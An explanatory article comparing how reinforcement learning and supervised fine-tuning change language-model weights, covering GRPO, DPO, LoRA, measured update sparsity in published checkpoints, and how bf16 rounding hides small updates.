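# How reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning change a language model's weights, generalisation and memorisation

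## The two training methods and how a change in weights is measured

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. Most of this later training uses two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict the tokens of answers it is given. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and the training procedure updates it according to the rewards they receive. The reward is often an outcome reward, a single score for the whole answer that is 1 if the final result is right and 0 if not. When a program can check the result, as in mathematics or code, researchers call the method RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

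Since 2025, several groups have reported that reinforcement learning (RL) changed fewer of a model's weights than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), worked with far smaller trainable add-ons and did less damage to the model's existing abilities. The contrast is often summarised as "SFT memorises and RL generalises". However, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalise as well as RL when it has enough training answers from an appropriate source. Much of the dispute depends on how researchers define and measure these effects.

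### Weights and gradient steps

A language model turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them step by step, mostly by multiplying them by weight matrices. A weight matrix $W$ is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying it by an input list $x$ gives an output list $h = Wx$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $W$ sets how much the $j$-th input number contributes to the $i$-th output number. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 has 80 layers with seven such matrices each, or 560 in total (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*).

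Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on the training data. The gradient lists, for every single weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \eta \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small constant. If a weight is 0.8, its derivative is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001, the new value is 0.798. Practical optimisers rescale the steps, but the principle is the same. Full fine-tuning can update every weight in the model this way, thousands of times. SFT and RL both consist of such steps but differ in what produces the gradient.

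### The two formulas

Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers. The prompt is $x$, the answer is $y$, its $t$-th token is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before that one. A model writes an answer token by token, so the logarithm of the answer's probability is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

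With this shorthand, the two formulas that Morris and colleagues set out become:

$$\text{SFT:}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$\text{RL:}\quad \nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of examples in it. The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and strongly negative when it is close to 0. The SFT loss adds up the negative of this logarithm for each token of the given answer, so it is larger when the model gives those tokens lower probabilities. In the RL line, $J$ is the average reward, $\nabla_\theta$ means "gradient with respect to the weights", and $R(y)$ is the reward of the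 answer. Training moves the weights down the slope of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ in SFT and up the slope of $J$ in RL.

The gradient of the SFT loss, with its sign flipped, is the RL formula with two changes. The answer $y$ comes from a fixed dataset instead of being sampled from the model, and the factor $R(y)$ is replaced by a constant 1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, makes the same comparison for half a dozen training methods, describing each by its data source and a "gradient coefficient", which is 1 for SFT.

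Most RL algorithms replace the raw reward with an advantage, which is the answer's reward minus a baseline. The baseline is often the mean reward of several answers to the same prompt.

### One problem, four answers

Suppose a model can give five answers to a mathematics problem. Answers A and E are right, and B, C and D are wrong. E is the solution printed in the textbook. The model produces A, B, C and D with a probability of 24% each, and E with a probability of 4%.

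RL samples four answers, A, B, C and D. Their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25, so A has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25 each. Suppose this toy model stores one adjustable score per answer, and each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Because the advantages add up to zero, the policy gradient for each sampled answer's score equals that answer's advantage. A step of size 1 therefore raises A's score by 0.75, lowers those of B, C and D by 0.25 each and leaves E's unchanged.

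SFT on the textbook solution raises E's score by 0.96 (one minus E's probability) and lowers every other answer's score by that answer's own probability, 0.24.

| Answer | Before | After one RL step | After one SFT step on E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 24% | 46% | 22% |
| B, C, D (wrong), each | 24% | 17% | 22% |
| E (right, textbook) | 4% | 3.6% | 12% |

Although A is correct, the SFT step treats it exactly like the three wrong answers, because the SFT loss only distinguishes the target from other text. RL never sampled E, so it did not reinforce E, and E loses a little probability as A's probability rises. A real model has no separate score for each answer. Its answers share the same weights, so making A more likely also makes similar answers more likely.

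If the four answers are all wrong or all right, each reward equals the mean (0 or 1), so every advantage is 0. Each term of the gradient is then multiplied by zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will get all four answers wrong in about 66% of groups. With 64 samples per problem, as in *DeepSeekMath*, this drops to about 0.1%.

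### GRPO and the source of the text

The procedure in the example is close to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced and which most of the experiments on RLVR use in some variant. Its predecessor PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to supply the baseline. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with its group. For rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ the advantage is

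$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation turns the 0.75 and −0.25 of the example into 1.73 and −0.58. It also amplifies rare successes, so one right answer among 64 has an advantage of about 7.9. When all rewards are equal, the formula would divide zero by zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes. Some researchers only subtract the mean, as the AI company Thinking Machines does in *LoRA Without Regret*. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other algorithms because it calculates the advantage entirely by comparing samples within the group.

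Under an outcome reward, every token of an answer gets the same advantage. When a solution is wrong, training therefore makes its correct steps less likely along with its mistakes, and it can distinguish the two only over many samples.

On-policy data is text that the current model has just written. Text from any other source, such as a person, a stronger model or a much older copy of the same model, is off-policy. GRPO is on-policy except for a small lag, because it may take several steps on one batch of answers. It corrects for this lag using the ratio of each token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote the batch, and it clips that ratio to limit how far a stale batch can move the model.

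This distinction does not exactly match the one between RL and SFT, because one can sample answers from the model, discard the wrong ones and run ordinary SFT on the rest. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) treats this as an RL algorithm when the samples are fresh, meaning that they come from the model as it changes during training. It is then mathematically the same as RL with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. *DeepSeekMath* compared fresh samples with samples from the model as it stood before this training began, using the same loss, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The scores were similar early on, when the two sources were nearly the same model, but fresh samples later gave clearly better results on two mathematics benchmarks.

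### KL divergence

To measure how far training has moved a model's behaviour, researchers use the KL divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as the trained model produces text that was unlikely under the starting model. In the toy problem, if RL continues until the model always gives answer A, the divergence is $\log(1/0.24)$, about 1.4. If SFT continues until the model always gives the textbook answer E, the divergence is $\log(1/0.04)$, about 3.2. Both models now solve the problem every time, but the SFT model has moved more than twice as far from the starting model. If the textbook had given answer A, SFT would also have ended at 1.4.

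The measure is not symmetric. Swapping the two policies gives $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \| \pi)$, which is an average over text from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues call this the forward direction and the version above the reverse direction.

Many RL recipes penalise KL divergence to keep the model close to its starting point. Some subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, while *DeepSeekMath* adds it directly to the loss, with a factor of 0.04. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without this penalty, as did Morris and colleagues in their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, so the penalty is probably not the only reason RL changes models gently.

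### DPO, a borderline case

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed set of pairs, each holding a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, score each answer by how much likelier the trained model makes it than a frozen reference model does:

$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

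The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores of a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually the model before training, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A gradient step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the step is largest for pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order.

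Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "RL-free" because the model samples nothing during training and there is no separate reward model. But they derive it from the standard RL objective, reward minus a KL penalty, so there is also a case for calling it RL. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) count DPO as RL in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, and only four of the ten published models in their main comparison come from on-policy training. The paper's claims about "RL" therefore cover more methods than GRPO alone.

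### LoRA, and why few is not the same as low-rank

Full fine-tuning of a large model takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze each chosen weight matrix $W$ and train only an addition to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where $r$ is small. $B$ starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Most implementations also multiply $BA$ by a scaling constant. This add-on, called an adapter, has $r(d+k)$ trainable parameters, while the full matrix has $d \times k$. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with $r = 8$ as its example. The full matrix has 16,777,216 entries and the adapter has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. At $r = 1$, the adapter has 8,192.

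The restriction that LoRA imposes concerns rank, the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts. Update sparsity is a different quantity: Mukherjee and colleagues define it as the share of weights that are the same before and after training. (They count two values as the same if they differ by no more than 0.00001, a tolerance meant to allow for rounding in the stored numbers.) Two possible updates to a small matrix show how far the properties can come apart:

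$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal matrix changes only 4 of the 16 weights, a sparsity of 75%, but it has full rank, 4, because it acts on each of the four input numbers independently. The matrix of ones changes every weight, but its output is always a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 1), so its rank is 1 and LoRA with $r = 1$ can represent it exactly. A 4,096 by 4,096 diagonal update leaves 99.98% of the weights unchanged, yet no LoRA with a rank below 4,096 can represent it exactly.

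A rank-one adapter normally changes every entry of the matrix it is attached to, so the finding that RL changes few weights does not explain why RL works with tiny adapters. Neither the number of weights changed nor the size of the adapter measures how large the changes are or how they affect the model's answers.

### What "memorise" and "forget" mean

Researchers use "memorisation" in at least two senses. One is verbatim memorisation, which means that the model can reproduce its training text. Researchers commonly test for this by giving the model the beginning of a training document and checking whether it continues with the exact original words. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this discoverable memorisation and also lists looser versions that also count close paraphrases.

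Rule memorisation means that the model keeps applying the rule from training even when the prompt gives a different one. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tests for it with a card game in which the model must combine four cards to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. The test prompt gives their values as 11, 12 and 13. For a hand of queen, 2, 3 and 4, one solution under the new rule is 12 × 2 × (4 − 3). A model that still applies the old rule might answer 10 × 3 − 2 − 4, which makes 24 but counts the queen as 10. It can make this mistake on a hand it never saw in training, without copying any training text. A footnote in the paper defines memorisation as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but the card game measures whether a rule transfers, so the title is easy to misread as a claim about stored text.

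Forgetting is the loss of abilities the model had before further training. Shenfeld and colleagues measure it as the drop in scores on benchmarks unrelated to the new task, such as general knowledge questions after training on chemistry. A model can forget a lot without memorising any text.

### Two candidate explanations

One possible explanation for these differences between RL and SFT is the amount of information in the training signal. Thinking Machines estimates that an outcome reward carries at most about one bit per answer, whereas SFT trains the model on every token of a written solution, including its wording and layout. Morris and colleagues add that RL separates the useful information from the rest, because features of an answer that matter for success correlate with the reward, while everything else averages out over fresh samples. SFT has no such filter, so the model has to learn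 the whole text. On this view, a small adapter is enough for RL because there is little to store. The argument concerns capacity and doesn't limit how many weights change, since a single trained number can change every weight in a matrix.

The other proposal, a conjecture by Mukherjee and colleagues, is that updates are sparse mainly because the training data are close to what the model would write anyway, so learning from them takes less change. Shenfeld and colleagues make a similar argument about forgetting. RL can only reweight answers that the model already produces with some frequency, and among the many ways of solving a task it tends to settle on one near the starting policy. SFT moves the model toward the supplied answers, however far they are from that policy. This argument is about the distance between distributions, and explaining how many weights change takes a further step.

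The proposals are compatible, and comparing RL with SFT cannot distinguish them, because RL on a checked answer has both a sparse reward and on-policy text. The two features can be separated by having a teacher grade every token of the model's own answers, which makes the signal dense while keeping the text on-policy. This training should need as much capacity as SFT if the sparsity of the reward is what matters, and should look like RL if the source of the text is what matters.

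## How many weights changed in published models

The claim that RL changes only a small part of a model rests largely on measurements that Mukherjee and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Most of these measurements required no new training, because developers often publish checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from before and after a training stage, and anyone can download both and subtract one from the other.

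### Ten models before and after RL

Mukherjee and colleagues measured update sparsity, the share of weights that stay the same after training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, a tolerance that other researchers have since disputed. A sparse update does not make the model itself sparse, because most of the unchanged weights are not zero and the trained model still uses them.

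The main comparison covers ten models and seven algorithms, including GRPO, PPO and DPO. RL left between 68.5% and 96.0% of each model's weights unchanged. The GRPO model from *DeepSeekMath* had the lowest percentage, and a version of Eurus 7B trained with KTO, a preference method in the same family as DPO, had the highest. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO for more than 8,000 steps, starting from a pretrained model with no SFT, yet 86.0% of its weights were unchanged.

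By contrast, SFT left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged across three pairs of checkpoints. Tulu 3 8B, a model based on Meta's Llama 3.1, went through both kinds of training. SFT left 6.8% of its weights unchanged, and the DPO stage that followed left 81.4% unchanged.

Mukherjee and colleagues note that the larger models in a family tend to have sparser updates, but a sparser update to a larger model can still change more weights. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 had a sparsity of 95.2% after DPO, so 4.8% of its weights, or about 3.4 billion, changed. That is more than twice the 1.5 billion or so that changed in the 8-billion version.

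The share of unchanged weights can fall below 68.5%. An appendix lists a share of 53.2% for a Mistral model trained with ORPO, another preference method. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO themselves from the SFT checkpoint of Tulu 3 8B, with small batches of 32 examples, only 63.3% of the weights stayed the same. The published Tulu model started from the same checkpoint and used the same algorithm, so ordinary training settings can probably shift the figure by almost 20 points.

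Sparsity also depends on the length of training. Mukherjee and colleagues examined 21 checkpoints from a run of PRIME, an on-policy algorithm that also uses a model to estimate rewards for the steps within an answer. Sparsity fell during training and levelled off near 80%. By the end, about 20% of the weights differed from their starting values. Another 8% had changed but returned to their starting values when later updates cancelled earlier ones, and 72% never changed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for over 20 times as many steps and still had a sparsity of 86.0%, which also suggests that sparsity does not keep falling towards zero, although the model and algorithm were different.

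### Scattered changes with nearly full rank

In the DPO and PRIME models, RL changed a similar fraction of the weights in nearly every matrix of every layer, rather than concentrating its changes in a few layers. The exception was the layer normalisation parameters, a small set that rescales the numbers passing through a layer. These hardly changed.

The updates also had nearly full rank. In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report rank, the average rank of the update matrices was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. LoRA restricts updates to low rank, so a small adapter could not exactly reproduce these updates from RL with full fine-tuning.

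However, scattered changes would normally give an update high rank. If a fifth of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix change, each row has about 820 changed entries, in different places from those in other rows, and such rows are almost never exact combinations of one another. Rank also counts every direction equally, however small the change in that direction. Another measure is the share of directions needed to make up 99% of an update's size (the sum of its squared entries). *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of about 88% for other models trained with the usual optimiser. Neither measure rules out that a much simpler update would have the same effect on the model's answers.

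### Retraining only the weights that changed

If RL changes only some of the weights, it might be enough to train those weights alone. To test this, Mukherjee and colleagues first ran full fine-tuning and compared the result with the starting model. They then made a mask $m$, a list with a 1 for every weight that had changed and a 0 for every other weight. Finally they went back to the starting model and trained it again with the same data, settings and number of steps, but multiplied each gradient by the mask:

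$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \, \big(m \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so a weight with a 0 in the mask never moves.

The retraining experiment used two quite different algorithms, DPO and PRIME. The DPO run trained Tulu 3 8B for one pass over a fixed set of preference pairs. The PRIME run trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, for 15 passes over school and competition problems, with four sampled answers per problem. The retrained and fully trained models agreed to within 0.00001 in 94.0% of their weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. For both algorithms, they agreed to within 0.0001 in every weight.

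Mukherjee and colleagues compare this with Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which proposes that a large network contains a small subnetwork that can match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that training only the subnetwork should also produce nearly the same weight values as training the whole network.

The agreement figures make this conjecture look stronger than it is because they include the frozen weights, which agree automatically. Suppose the full DPO run left 81.4% of the weights unchanged, as in the published Tulu model. The starting model would then already match the fully trained model in 81.4% of its weights. Retraining raised this to 94.0%, so about two thirds of the remaining 18.6% ended up with matching values, which is still substantial. Mukherjee and colleagues do not report how many of the starting model's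 weights would have passed the test at the looser tolerance, so the 100% agreement is hard to interpret.

The retrained models did slightly better on tests. For DPO, the average over five reasoning and knowledge tests rose from 40.3% to 41.9%. For PRIME, the score on MATH500 (500 competition problems) rose from 69.8% to 72.2%, with the largest gain on the hardest problems, from 40.3% to 45.5%. But 2.4 points on MATH500 is only 12 problems, and Mukherjee and colleagues report no repeated runs. It is safer to conclude that freezing the other weights did no harm than that it helped.

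This method does not yet reduce the compute needed for training, because obtaining the mask requires a full run. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest looking for ways to identify the subnetwork early, or reusing part of a mask from an algorithm that needs less compute, such as DPO, in one that needs more, such as PPO.

Choosing the weights at random may be simpler. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) picked 1% of the weights before training and trained only those with GRPO, in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They tried 20 random selections, any two of which had only about 1% of their weights in common. Nearly all of them matched or beat full fine-tuning on mathematics problems and a name-sorting task. Scores stayed roughly the same with as few as 0.05% of the weights but fell sharply at 0.01%. Training collapsed more often than with full fine-tuning.

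Their explanation is that a small RL step only needs to move the model in a few directions, and that many different sets of weights can produce the same movement. Suppose, for example, a model's behaviour depends only on the sum of 1,000 weights. Moving all of them by 0.001 raises the sum by 1, and so does moving any ten of them 100 times as far, by 0.1. Similarly, Adewuyi and colleagues used a learning rate 100 times higher for the 1% masks than for full fine-tuning. They estimate that about 44 directions matter for the smaller model on the sorting task. This does not explain why training already fails with about 49,000 weights, far more than 44.

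If training almost any 1% of the weights is enough, at least in small models, then a good test score after retraining does not show that the full run had found a special set of weights. The partial match in weight values is stronger evidence for Mukherjee and colleagues' conjecture, because a random mask would probably not reproduce it.

### Overlap between runs

Another way to find out whether some weights are special is to check whether separate runs change the same ones. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated what share of the weights that changed in one run also changed in a second run. The chance level is the share of all weights that the second run changed. If the second run changed 36.7% of the model's weights at random, it would change about 36.7% of those that the first run changed.

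| What differed between the runs | Run 1's changed weights that run 2 also changed | Chance | Run 2's changed weights that run 1 also changed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% | 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm (DPO, then PRIME) | 59.1% | 23.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% |

The random seed determines the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the training examples. In the first row, each run changed 367 of every 1,000 weights. Two random selections of that size would share about 135 weights, but the two runs shared 222. In the other rows, the two directions give different percentages because one run changed more weights than the other.

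All six figures are well above chance, so the starting model must influence which weights change. But even when only the seed differed, about 40% of the weights that changed in one run did not change in the other. A mask from an earlier run would therefore miss many of the weights that a new run would change.

Some weights may be easier to change than others, for example because of how computers round stored numbers. This would produce overlap whatever the model was learning, so the overlap does not show that the overlapping weights are important for the task either.

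### Training method or source of the data

Separating the effect of the training method from the effect of the answers' source requires unusual combinations: SFT on text close to what the model would write, and RL on text far from it.

Rejection sampling, which is SFT on the model's own correct answers, is an example of the first combination. A variant called RAFT++ repeats the sampling and training over several rounds. For the second combination, Mukherjee and colleagues use DPO, which learns from a fixed dataset. Developers often run SFT on the same data first, because the answers would otherwise be unfamiliar to the model when DPO starts.

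| Training | Model | Answers | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on supplied answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Unfamiliar | 6.8% |
| SFT with rejection sampling | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Model's own, correct | 91.2% |
| SFT with repeated rejection sampling (RAFT++) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Model's own, correct | 69.4% |
| DPO after SFT | Tulu 3 8B | Familiar | 81.4% |
| DPO without SFT on the data first | Zephyr 7B | Unfamiliar | 7.7% |
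| GRPO with KL penalty | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Model's own | 69.8% |
| GRPO without KL penalty | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Model's own | 68.8% |

Rejection sampling changed few of the weights and DPO on unfamiliar data changed most of them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if RL itself made updates sparse. Repeated rejection sampling arguably counts as RL, but the 91.2% figure comes from a single round, which is plain SFT on a fixed set of the model's own answers.

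This also helps to explain why the off-policy models had sparse updates too. Of the ten published models, the six off-policy ones had an average sparsity of 86%, compared with 78% for the four on-policy ones, so a sparse update evidently doesn't require fresh samples. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that it is enough for the text to be close to what the model already tends to write.

Closeness might matter because an SFT step raises a token's score in proportion to one minus its probability. The gradient is 0.05 for a token with 95% probability and 0.9 for one with 10%. A model's own answers consist mostly of high-probability tokens, so they produce small gradients.

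AdamW, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with consistently small gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. The choice of optimiser also affects how many weights change. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues report that about 91% of weights were unchanged with AdamW and over 99.9% with plain gradient steps.

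The GRPO comparison in the table is evidence against two alternative explanations, the KL penalty and gradient clipping, which caps the overall size of a gradient. Both limit how far training can move the model, but the two sparsity figures differ by only one point. SimPO, a preference method without a KL term, also left 86.5% of the weights unchanged in the main comparison.

There is less evidence that RL on unfamiliar data changes most of the weights. It depends mainly on Zephyr, for which Mukherjee and colleagues report 7.7% of weights unchanged in a table but 6.8% in the text. They do not name the checkpoint they compared it with. If it was the original pretrained model, the figure would also reflect changes from any SFT in between. They list a second DPO model at 6.8%, but it has the same name and figure as the SFT model in the row above, and they do not discuss it.

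One of the paper's ten models also fits the explanation poorly. Its developers applied ORPO to a pretrained Mistral model without SFT beforehand, using a fixed dataset. Those data were unfamiliar by the standard used for Zephyr, yet 76.9% of the weights stayed the same. The two models trained with rejection sampling also differ by more than 20 percentage points in the share of weights that changed, although both learned from their own answers. RAFT++ changed more weights even though its samples were fresher, perhaps because it trained for longer.

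### Differences between the checkpoints

Published checkpoints also differ in learning rate, amount of data and number of training steps, and some of these differences could produce the gap between SFT and RL on their own. A higher learning rate moves the weights further at each step, so more of them cross the 0.00001 threshold whatever the training method. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 in their own DPO and PRIME runs, but they did not match learning rates across the published SFT and RL models, whose developers had not always released their exact settings.

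SFT may also change more weights because it often has to teach a model that only continues text to follow instructions, while RL usually starts from a model that already does. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because its RL stage started from a pretrained model and still left most weights unchanged. But the comparison includes no SFT model that started from the same checkpoint and trained for as long.

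Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that fully controlled experiments were too expensive for them, and that by varying one factor at a time they may have missed the effects of several factors acting together. A cleaner test would train copies of one model with the same optimiser, learning rate, batch size and number of steps, and vary only the source of the answers. The rejection-sampling result is still good evidence that SFT does not have to change most of a model's weights. It is unclear how much of the difference between published SFT and RL models comes from the data, and how much from learning rates and training time.

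## Why so many weights appear unchanged

Some weights that look unchanged after training did change, but by too little to alter the stored number. Most published language models store each weight in bf16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and seven for the digits. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the weight.

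### Rounding and the master copy

Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. A common learning rate in RL is 0.000001, and in normal training AdamW's steps are at most about as large as the learning rate. If a step moves a stored weight near 0.02 by 0.000001, the new value still rounds to the old one. The bf16 value changes only when the weight has moved more than half the gap, about 0.000061, which takes about 61 steps of this size in the same direction.

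If a program rounded to bf16 after every step, small steps would never add up, because each would start again from the same stored value. Most training programs therefore keep a second copy of every weight in 32 bits, called the master copy. Near 0.02, neighbouring 32-bit values are only about 0.000000002 apart, so every step changes the master copy. The program rounds this copy to bf16 whenever the model processes text. Sixty steps can accumulate in the master copy without affecting the model's answers before one more step changes the bf16 value. Published checkpoints usually contain only the bf16 values, so comparing them misses whatever has accumulated in the master copy.

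Some developers leave out the master copy to save memory, and the small steps are then lost permanently. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) calculated how much of a step's expected benefit would survive bf16 rounding while a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was trained with SFT. At low learning rates, the surviving share was roughly proportional to the learning rate. Halving the learning rate therefore cut the benefit of a step to about a quarter, because each step was half as long and the surviving share halved too. This was ordinary SFT, so rounding can hide small updates whatever the training method.

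### Measuring the changes again

Rounding also causes a problem for the original measurements, which counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Below about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are at most about 0.0000076 apart, so a weight that small can move to the next stored value and still be counted as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a weight doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, passing more than 100 bf16 values without exceeding the threshold.

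Zhu and colleagues, who work at Meta and the University of Texas at Austin, used a tolerance that scales with the weight. They count the old value $w$ and the new value $\hat w$ as equal if

$$|\hat w - w| \le 0.001 \cdot \max(|w|, |\hat w|)$$

Two different neighbouring bf16 values always differ by at least about 0.39%, so only identical stored values pass this test. (The format becomes coarser very close to zero, but hardly any weights are that small.)

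With this test, RL left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged in 12 models, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% in three SFT models. The gap between the methods remains, although many of the RL figures are lower than the original ones. The two lowest new RL figures, 36.3% and 38.4%, are for the ProRL models, which had unusually long training on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. In two models trained from the same pretrained model, Qwen3 14B, SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and RL left 68.3%.

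In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the old tolerance to measure two of the same RL models as Zhu and colleagues. They found that 77.4% of the weights of DeepScaleR, a mathematics model, were unchanged, whereas Zhu and colleagues found 53.8%. For DeepCoder, a programming model, the figures were 70.3% and 45.5%. The old tolerance apparently hid changes in about a quarter of all weights in these two models, which have 1.5 billion parameters each. The error could be larger or smaller in other models, depending on how many small weights they have.

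### Successive updates and whole runs

Several recent measurements compare a model's weights before and after a single update. They come from engineers who train the model on one group of computers and generate its answers on another. After an update, the second group needs the new weights, and sending a large model over an ordinary network can take many minutes. If few bf16 values have changed, the engineers can send only those.

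In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models from three families with GRPO, at a learning rate of 0.000003. Each step left about 99% of the bf16 weights unchanged, and this share stayed above 98% even at its lowest. Yet about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient, so zero gradients cannot explain why most weights stayed the same.

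The sizes of the weights explain most of this result. A change must be at least about 1/256 of a weight's size to show in bf16. At the learning rate in these experiments, a normal AdamW step is large enough only for weights below about 0.0008. With AdamW's default settings, a step can be at most ten times the learning rate, which is enough for weights up to about 0.008. Most weights in these models are larger. Miahi and Belilovsky predict from the weights' sizes alone that 95% to 98% of the weights will look the same after one step.

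*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao et al., 2026) compared the bf16 and 32-bit copies of the weights in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. Between consecutive transfers of weights to the computers that generate answers, about 99.4% of the bf16 weights stayed the same, while more than 99.4% of the 32-bit weights changed. Five variants of RL gave similar results. As expected, rounding the weights to a more precise format left more of the changes visible. The share of weights that changed was 2.4% in FP16, which has ten bits for the digits, compared with 0.6% in bf16 and 0.07% in the much coarser FP8.

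These figures of about 99% are not comparable with the 36% to 92% for whole training runs. If every step changed a random 1% of the weights, only about 2% would still be untouched after 400 steps, because $0.99^{400} \approx 0.018$. Whole runs leave far more weights unchanged, so later steps must mostly affect weights that have changed before. This overlap appears in the SparseRL-Sync measurements, where about three quarters of the positions that changed in a typical matrix at the tenth transfer had already changed in an earlier one. Ten transfers at 0.6% each can change at most 6% of the weights, so random changes would overlap far less. Small weights probably account for much of this overlap, since their bf16 values are close together and a small update can change them. A weight near a rounding boundary can also switch back and forth between the same two values.

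Miahi and Belilovsky also tested whether steps remain sparse when the model trains on older answers. They let the model write new answers only once every 32 steps, so most steps used text from an earlier version of it. More than 98.5% of the weights still didn't change at each step. The delay was short and the old answers came from nearly the same model, so the test provides little evidence about training on text from a person or another model.

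### Learning rate and direction

If rounding hides small changes, larger steps should reveal them. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, the sparsity largely disappeared, though they do not give a figure. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that most of the sparsity disappears when the weights are stored in 32 bits, although performance on the task does not improve.

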